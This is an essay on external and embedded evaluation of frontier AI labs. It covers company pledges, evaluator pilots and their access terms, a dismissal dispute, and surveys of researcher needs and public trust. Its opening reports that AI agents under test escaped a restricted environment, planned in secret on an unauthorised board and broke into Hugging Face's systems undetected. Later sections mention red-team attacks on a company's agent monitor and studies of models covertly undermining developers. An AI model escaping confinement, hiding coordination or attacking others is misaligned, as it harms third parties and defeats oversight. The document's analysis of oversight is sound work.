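The second assessment followed an actual attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. They planned the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI didn't know about this at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

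OpenAI invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. They worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They took no payment from OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

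The original plan allowed only two days for the investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* explains that OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to examine more data and run further experiments because the first dataset had limitations. The period they studied may also have grown. Fortune reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, but the version of the paper by Wijk and colleagues on Redwood's website gives the scope as 26 June to 13 July.

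The outside investigators' visits led to a 91-page report on how the agents worked together, published on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. Until then, the public had only the accounts of the companies involved. OpenAI could redact the investigators' report, but the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Readers therefore have more reason to believe the report than if OpenAI had chosen what to quote.

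The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, so they had to infer the agents' reasons from existing records. Records can show what an agent wrote and did, but it is much harder to learn from them why. With access to the model, the investigators could have recreated a decision and changed one detail, such as whether the agent believed it was in a simulation, to see whether it still attacked. They could also have compared the model's activations in the two cases.

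There was also far too much material for three people to read in six days. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. More access to records would have been of limited use without more time or better tools for reading them.

OpenAI's technical report describes the model that mainly drove the attack as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, so a test shortly before release would never have examined it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* uses the incident to argue this point, and the argument is hard to fault in this case.

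### METR's later reports

In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several weaknesses that OpenAI had not known about, much as METR had at Anthropic. Two exercises are a small sample, but each exposed faults with only three to six weeks of one person's work.

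METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. In such reviews, the company makes its case first, and the outside evaluator then checks the evidence and reasoning. The two most recent reviews, on 20 October and 5 November 2026, covered misalignment in high-stakes settings and the risks of automating AI research.

The November review shows how much an evaluator can contribute without studying a model's internals. It described how Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up the development of new models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that this worried people in the field and that some called for new regulation. To find out how much AI speeds up a company's research, an evaluator mainly needs records of the work and honest answers from the people doing it.

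### The September pledges

Before September 2026, companies decided case by case whether to allow each of these visits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then wrote in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the developer and have access to its systems, documents and staff. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

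"Employee-like" is a vague standard because employees' access varies widely. An interpretability researcher may work almost entirely with activations, which someone in sales may never see. A company could meet the exact wording of Altman's promise without showing evaluators any model internals.

Evaluators quickly tried to make the promise more specific. In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum proposed minimum conditions for their visits. OpenAI then published four areas and seven principles for outside assessments on 22 September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but less so for a finding that a model was trained badly, since attackers gain little from that and the public may need to know before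 the model's release.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 September. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims, and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them and report publicly on the results. Apollo warned that embedded evaluations might not "amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little effect on decisions. Influence over decisions is the hardest of these to write into a contract, because a company can give evaluators full access and still release the model despite their findings.

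### GovAI's seven design questions

The most complete plan for such work is *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), from GovAI, an AI policy research group. It divides the problem into seven questions and focuses on the risks of AI that companies use internally. Jacob Charnock also led the January paper that proposed access levels AL1 to AL3.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
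|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, model alignment | At least all three |
| How should they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar risk assessments or of senior alignment researchers |
| How long should they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
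| When should they come? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous work, plus investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all of these beforehand |
| What should the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
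| Where can evaluators take a serious concern? | Nowhere formal, a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or the government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and in time the government |

The recommendation on access defines "employee-like" access, at least for these three areas. If a company's senior alignment researchers study activations, its evaluators could too. This is close to Apollo's parity rule and, like that rule, doesn't guarantee evaluators access to activations at companies that never look at them.

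Charnock and colleagues also recommend that developers give evaluators any further information they request or explain their specific reason for refusing. This suits open-ended investigations, such as the one into Claude's Russian answers.

On-site work could also reduce the risk of leaks, because a company can keep its most sensitive systems on its own machines and control what leaves the building. But evaluators working there may see or overhear secrets unrelated to their assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervision, separate work areas and cooling-off periods before an evaluator can work elsewhere. However, supervision could make employees less frank.

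Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production, which supports the claim that on-site visits by AI evaluators are practical. But those inspectors generally act under laws that businesses can't opt out of, while AI evaluators come by invitation. Charnock and colleagues propose taking the gravest unresolved concerns to a government body, which would narrow that difference only if the government had power to act on them.

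### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first partner after Amodei's pledge. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards and assessing the models' alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

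On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Six people can cover far more than the one who visited in March. They can also watch the company over time, which matters when a model changes every few weeks.

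METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can't veto its conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive information. Redactions can partly serve as a veto if the company interprets "sensitive" broadly, so it matters a good deal whether METR tells readers how each one affected its conclusions.

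Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reason for the programme. Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and share their reasoned conclusions. This is a sensible compromise, but members of the public have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see themselves.

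Anthropic's outside evaluators include SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, as well as METR. Anthropic has also held early talks with Hugging Face, whose head of policy, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

METR also has to protect what it learns. In August, it disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but these attacks are a good reason for evaluators to use an AI company's own equipment when they handle its secrets.

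### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors have quite different jobs:

| Assessor | Main question | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would anyone notice? | Six people for four months | Selected models, including versions saved during training, plus training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
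| Goodfire | What do model internals reveal about problems during training? | Interpretability researchers using Goodfire's own platform | Model internals | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests missed? | A first phase limited to that run | Samples of saved models, transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
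| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only, after OpenAI has requested redactions |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for good results.)

The four evaluators' jobs complement each other. METR looks for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, while Transluce, a non-profit research lab, examines the tests themselves. Apollo checks whether training rewarded a model for undermining its developers, and Goodfire may be able to see such a tendency developing in the model's activations. If the four could share their findings, METR might use a strange pattern that Goodfire found in a model's activations to decide which transcripts to read.

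Goodfire's pilot is the only one centred on model internals and the least like an audit. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make their models safer. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work, although he welcomes the extra help with interpretability. Goodfire plans to publish what it learns, but its account will be less independent than those from the other pilots, and model internals are the part of the system that outsiders can least easily examine for themselves.

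Within its assigned training run, METR can set its own priorities, change its searches as it learns more, and run experiments to provoke hidden behaviour. But it can't choose a different training run in the first phase, even if its findings give it reason to suspect one. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed to another test of the company's monitoring.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. Transluce and its staff accept no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

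Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it isn't allowed to publish results about that model. The model behind the Hugging Face attack was also internal-only, so under the same terms Transluce could have discovered its behaviour and been unable to tell the public. It could still have told OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will receive the full report without redactions, and Transluce can take disputes directly to it. This follows Charnock and colleagues' advice on escalation, and would work well if the committee is willing to overrule the company's executives.

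Apollo's terms are more specific about what evaluators learn from employees. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system failed for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of unverified claims, but it also lets the company delay an embarrassing finding that Apollo can't prove another way.

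OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how a redaction affects what readers can judge. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential. Although they can't replace missing evidence, they stop a company from presenting a heavily restricted assessment as a full one, which was much easier when OpenAI approved every publication.

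### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

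Von Arx wants more contact with employees because they can tell evaluators what they are missing. This matters most for open-ended work. An evaluator can request a document only after learning that it exists, and an engineer complaining over lunch may be the first person to mention it. Reading Slack would serve the same purpose, but it would also expose a lot of private and commercially sensitive conversation. A search tool restricted to safety topics might be a reasonable compromise.

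OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and can get official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

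OpenAI is right that there are no standards, and Anthropic said the same when it announced its partnership with Accenture. But that doesn't explain why the terms fell short of what Altman had promised two months earlier, or why Anthropic could announce employee-like access for METR in October. Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks for much less, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He still considers the pilots valuable, which is reasonable because no law required OpenAI to run them.

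The dispute escalated in early December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said the pilot's terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that it might be unable to reach a definitive result.

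With access that narrow, Apollo could answer only a small part of what it set out to learn. It might find that one stage of training rewarded a model for undermining oversight, which would be an important finding. But if it found nothing, a later stage might still have rewarded the same behaviour. Apollo also couldn't tell whether models had tried to subvert the company during everyday internal use, because that requires records of that use. Apollo's right to describe these limits will matter a great deal if OpenAI doesn't widen the pilot, since readers could otherwise think a clean result covers much more than it does.

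### The dismissed researchers

In October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety over allegations that they had shared information with METR. The three later said they were worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI announced the four pilots, he wrote that Altman's pledge had been "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

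Korbak saw up close how OpenAI dealt with evaluators in his former role, but he also has a reason to resent the company. It is unclear from the public record whether any of the three broke a legitimate confidentiality rule. A company has to be able to discipline employees who give away secrets, even to people with good intentions.

Whoever was right, the dismissals probably made other employees more cautious. An engineer who knows that colleagues lost their jobs over contact with METR may stick to approved answers when METR interviews her. OpenAI could reduce this fear by telling staff in writing which subjects they may discuss with evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to that list.

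### Money, mergers and the next invitation

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, yet it pays Accenture for its evaluations. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, so it may be less dependent than a small firm would be. But it also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and a report that frightened them could hurt that work.

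Non-profits can more easily refuse payments from AI companies if they have other donors. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to turn down a company's money. But only that company can give it access to the company's closed models.

Goodfire has a more unusual conflict of interest. OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good as a separate company, which is some evidence that it values its independence. But if its owners or staff think OpenAI might make another offer, they have a financial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, has also invested in Goodfire, so the firm could face pressure from both companies.

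Disclosure would help readers judge these ties, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Those measures work best for individuals, such as an evaluator who is discussing a job with the company. They help less with a takeover of the evaluator's firm, because an entire firm can't recuse itself from its own assessment. Banning acquisition talks during an assessment and for a fixed period afterwards would be a better safeguard. A second evaluator could also repeat Goodfire's most important analyses on the same saved models, but OpenAI would then have to give at least one more outsider access to its model internals.

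## What surveys say about researchers' needs and public trust

When interviewers asked AI researchers in 2023 what they lacked, most said they wanted better information about models, stable versions and permission to fine-tune. Interpretability researchers were the main group that needed activations and weights. Polls show that most Americans want outsiders to test AI, but experiments have had mixed results on whether an outside certificate makes people trust a system more.

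### What researchers asked for in 2023

In April 2023, Bucknall and Trager collected 66 AI safety papers published since 2020 and recorded which operations each used. They started with papers from five AI organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and added papers that cited those. They also interviewed 12 researchers, most for about half an hour, about their own work, the access that research generally requires, and how this might change.

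Company researchers studied models built by their own organisation in 26 of 37 papers. Academic researchers did so in only 1 of 18 papers, and used open-weight models in 10 and a commercial interface in 5. Researchers relied on a commercial interface alone in 5 of the 15 papers on evaluation, but in none of the 44 on alignment or interpretability.

Published papers can't show what researchers would do with more access, because they only cover projects that researchers were able to start. The interviews partly fill this gap. Seven interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said that access largely determined which projects they pursued. Eight complained about missing information. For example, without the training data, a researcher who sees worrying behaviour can't tell whether the model copied it from an example or developed it without one.

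From this evidence, Bucknall and Trager drew up a list of features for a "research API", an interface for outside researchers:

| What researchers wanted | Why they wanted it | Internals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the model's size, training and data | To explain behaviour as well as record it | None |
| Old versions that stay available | To repeat experiments and compare models | None |
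| Families of models that differ in one respect | To isolate the effect of size or training | None |
| Fine-tuning | To find abilities that appear only after it | The interface changes weights, but researchers needn't see them |
| Logits and a choice of sampling method | To measure performance and robustness | Logits |

They left out reading or changing activations and weights because these were sensitive and the methods that used them were immature. One interviewee said that evaluators "wouldn't know what to do with" activations. This was a reasonable judgement for 2023, although only two of the 12 interviewees worked on interpretability. Those two said they needed nearly everything. Researchers generally agreed that mature interpretability tools would be especially valuable for safety evaluations, but disagreed about whether such tools were realistic.

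### Mozilla's map of access programmes

A year later, *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, examined what companies offered researchers. It studied OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection, using public documents and interviews with outside researchers, mostly in March and April 2024. Harrington and Vermeulen chose companies that already had some programme for researchers or some way to report harm, so the rest of the industry may well have offered less.

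Many of these companies let customers sample from and fine-tune their models, but researchers often couldn't get the base model (the version before fine-tuning), related models of different sizes, or the safety filters. The leading developers withheld their training data, and none of the six shared information about how people used their products.

Many of the obstacles researchers faced were unrelated to model internals. Large experiments were expensive, and it was often unclear which version of a model a researcher was using. Companies could also suspend the accounts of people who tested for faults, and few had a good appeals process, so a university group could lose a project before it needed access to internals.

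Harrington and Vermeulen made eight recommendations. They asked companies to:

- subsidise researchers' use of their models
- offer researchers fast appeals against suspensions
- protect good-faith testers from legal action
- keep model versions clear and stable
- provide deeper access to models and data through a structured programme
- support the collection of usage data from volunteers
- publish transparency reports

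The Mozilla proposal calls on policymakers to create a researcher access programme run by an independent intermediary, because companies that choose the researchers can favour projects that suit their own priorities or threaten their business less. Bucknall and Trager had suggested a milder measure, a board that would judge research proposals independently of the company's own research. The Mozilla proposal would do more to solve the problem evaluators now face at OpenAI and Anthropic, which still decide whom to admit.

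Mozilla's recommendations cover external researchers, whom Harrington and Vermeulen define as people who work on a non-profit basis or for a recognised public-interest mission. A commercial interpretability firm such as Goodfire would probably have to get access some other way.

### What evaluators say now

Sensitivity remains a reason for leaving activations out of a research API, but the other reason has weakened since 2023. Researchers can now collect activations from open-weight models with a trillion weights, and Anthropic has used tools for reading activations to find signs that a model had recognised a test but not said so in its output.

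Evaluators' demands have changed too. In 2023, interviewees thought researchers could still do plenty of useful evaluation by sending prompts and reading answers. In May 2026, Apollo Research warned that without deeper access, outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Apollo wants more access itself, and its warning doesn't show how many other evaluators agree.

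Evaluators also took part in RUSI's workshops, but these covered the risks of access rather than which operations evaluators lacked. Repeating the 2023 interviews with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and academic groups would be inexpensive. Interviewers could ask each group to name a question it had failed to answer and the access it would have needed to answer it. This would be more informative than asking whether they want more access, since few would say no.

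### What the public wants

Surveys of the public have covered simpler questions. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, commissioned a poll in nine countries before the 2023 AI Safety Summit and found widespread support for safety testing.

More recent American polls also asked who should be in charge. According to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals*, Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey that ran from 25 April to 5 May 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should decide how such AI is developed. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) covers a poll by another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and Verasight's *Americans want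 better AI safety guardrails* (2026) both report surveys from June 2026.

| Poll | People asked | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | US adults, spring 2025 | Who should test AI systems before release? | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Future of Life Institute | US adults, 2025 | Who should determine the development of advanced AI? | International scientific bodies, government regulators and independent scientific bodies ranked above AI companies |
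| The Hill | Republican voters, May 2026 | Should testing be mandatory? | Mandatory 71%, voluntary 17%, no testing before release 12% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Should government review of the most capable models be required or voluntary? | Required 65%, voluntary 22%, not sure 13% |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, 18–19 June 2026 | Do you support required independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment? | Support 89%, oppose 11% |
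| Verasight | The same adults | Who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe? | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough to say 56% |

Support for outside testing is clearly broad. Two of the polls come from campaigners, but Gallup and Verasight found similar majorities. The exact percentages are much less meaningful because they depend on the wording. Across eight AI Policy Institute questions, support for federal oversight ranged from 59 percent for national-security testing to 78 percent for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. Verasight's 89 percent comes from a question with no "not sure" among its published answers. The question about whom to trust let people say they didn't know enough, and more than half did.

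*Frontier AI Auditing* cites polling to argue that Americans prefer independent experts even to government testers. Gallup's figures fit that claim, with 72 percent choosing experts and 48 percent choosing the government, but they don't show that people want experts instead of the government. The percentages add up to more than 100, so people could choose several testers, and at least 20 percent must have chosen both. "Independent experts" is also an appealing, broad phrase that could describe a professor, METR or a large consulting firm.

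In another summary of polling by the Future of Life Institute, 69 percent of people included AI researchers at universities and non-profits, along with international bodies, among the sources they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. But people who trust academics' advice may not want them to examine a company's weights. None of the questions in the table covers whether testers should see inside a model, or whether five testers would be better than one.

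Demand for testing also hasn't come with greater trust in AI. Gallup's *Looking to the Future* (2026), a survey of 3,152 US adults in June 2026, found that trust remained low and largely unchanged over the past year, although more people used AI and considered themselves knowledgeable about it. The survey is weak evidence about whether audits build trust. METR's report on four companies had appeared only the month before, and many respondents had probably never heard of it. The companies didn't promise to admit embedded evaluators until September.

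### Experiments with labels

To find out whether outside checks raise trust, researchers have to show some people a checked system and others an unchecked one. Existing experiments mostly use labels or seals, which are a crude substitute for an audit report.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found the clearest positive effect. In three experiments, people read about AI systems with or without a label certifying that the system was trustworthy. The label increased both their trust and their intention to use the system, and a label that listed the principles behind it worked better than a plain one. The first experiment had 128 participants, whom the researchers recruited through social media and direct messages. Their average age was about 28 and most lived in Germany, so they may not represent the wider public.

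*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered study, found that seals generally made no difference to people's trust in an AI system, except that people who trusted the institution issuing the seal also trusted the system more. This may mean that a respected auditor's seal can increase trust in a system. Unless the researchers assigned trusted and distrusted issuers at random, it could also mean that some people are more willing to trust both institutions and machines.

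Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" didn't significantly change how people judged three specific driving scenarios, but it did make the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. The participants didn't read about audits, but the result is a reason to use the word carefully in audit reports, because it can make a system seem more benevolent without giving readers any information about its safety.

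These results don't settle whether a real audit would raise trust. The experiments used different labels, issuers and systems, and a short label leaves out what a good audit report would contain, such as the evaluator's methods and the requests the company refused. Participants in Wischnewski and colleagues' study wanted verification seals more than any other kind but understood them least. People told that an auditor examined a model's activations might not understand what that means either.

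### Who issues the certificate

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) argued that auditing can contribute to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has meaningful consequences. The seal experiment supports the first condition, because it mattered who issued the seal. The second condition may be harder to meet at companies that can release a model despite an evaluator's objections.

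In *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch (2023) used an online experiment to test which certifiers people approve of across four areas in which AI makes decisions. Approval was highest for the government, followed by non-profits and then for-profit firms. If this carries over to the most advanced models, a non-profit such as METR would start with more public approval than a for-profit firm such as Accenture, whatever the quality of their work. The result also complicates the claim that the public prefers independent experts to the government. People may like the idea of an independent expert but choose the government when they have to pick an actual institution.

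Some people care less about who does the checking. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, one participant wanted a central body to stop companies from each inventing their own labels, but another comment was that a correct result matters most. On that view, an outside auditor matters only if it makes a correct result more likely.

De Almeida and colleagues found that seeing a system with a certification label reduced people's trust in unlabelled ones. This would be useful if unlabelled systems were more dangerous, but some developers may be unable to afford an audit or may not have received one yet. Companies that could pay for evaluators would then gain trust at the expense of smaller rivals whose models might be just as safe.

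OwnYourAI, summarising another study for businesses, reports that unreliable performance damaged trust in certified AI more than in uncertified AI, because the certificate had raised expectations. If that result holds up, a company that advertises a narrow audit as general approval risks its own reputation as well as its users' safety.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) proposes two protections to make trust in certifiers more reasonable: certifiers should have no conflict of interest with the AI industry, and somebody should regularly check whether different certifiers reach consistent results. These checks would matter more as more evaluators take part. If five evaluators disagree about a model, their disagreement may be useful to an engineer but could leave the public less trusting than one confident verdict would.

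### What the evidence does for the participation argument

The case for wider participation depends on people trusting findings more when more outsiders can take part. The polls support a weaker claim, that most people don't want to leave safety to the companies. The experiments suggest that the certifier's identity may also matter, which favours choosing evaluators the public already respects. None of the experiments varied the number of evaluators, their fields of expertise or the depth of their evaluations.

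Higher trust wouldn't show that a model was safer, since a dishonest label could have raised trust just as much in these experiments. An experiment on access to internals should therefore measure whether people trust safer models more than less safe ones, and researchers could adapt the auditing games for this.

Researchers would start with two sets of models, one with planted faults like those in AuditBench and one without. Two separate teams of real auditors would examine every model, so that nobody knew the answer from an earlier attempt. One team would see only outputs, while the other could also read activations and fine-tune the model. Each team would write a short public report in the same format. Members of the public would then read randomly chosen reports and say whether they would trust each model with a task that mattered to them.

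Here is an invented result:

| What the auditors could examine | Readers who trusted a sound model | Readers who trusted a faulty model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Outputs and internals | 75% | 65% | 10 points |

In this example, the auditors' access to internals raised readers' trust but made readers worse at telling sound models from faulty ones. That could happen if the mention of activations impressed readers even when the auditors had missed the fault. A survey that measured only average trust would make this look like a success.

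The researchers could test the effect of broader participation at the same time by assigning some models to one evaluator and others to a group that included domain experts and academics. To separate the effect of better findings from the effect of naming more auditors, they could also show some readers the same report with only the description of the auditors changed. They would need to tell those readers afterwards that the description was false.

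Such a study would need about 1,560 readers in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in trust from 50 to 55 percent. That is roughly as many people in total as Gallup surveyed in June 2026. Detecting a 5-point change in the difference in trust between sound and faulty models would take about four times as many people if each read only one report. Having each person judge several reports would reduce that number, but the researchers would also need enough models and audit teams to be sure that one unusually good auditor hadn't produced the whole effect.
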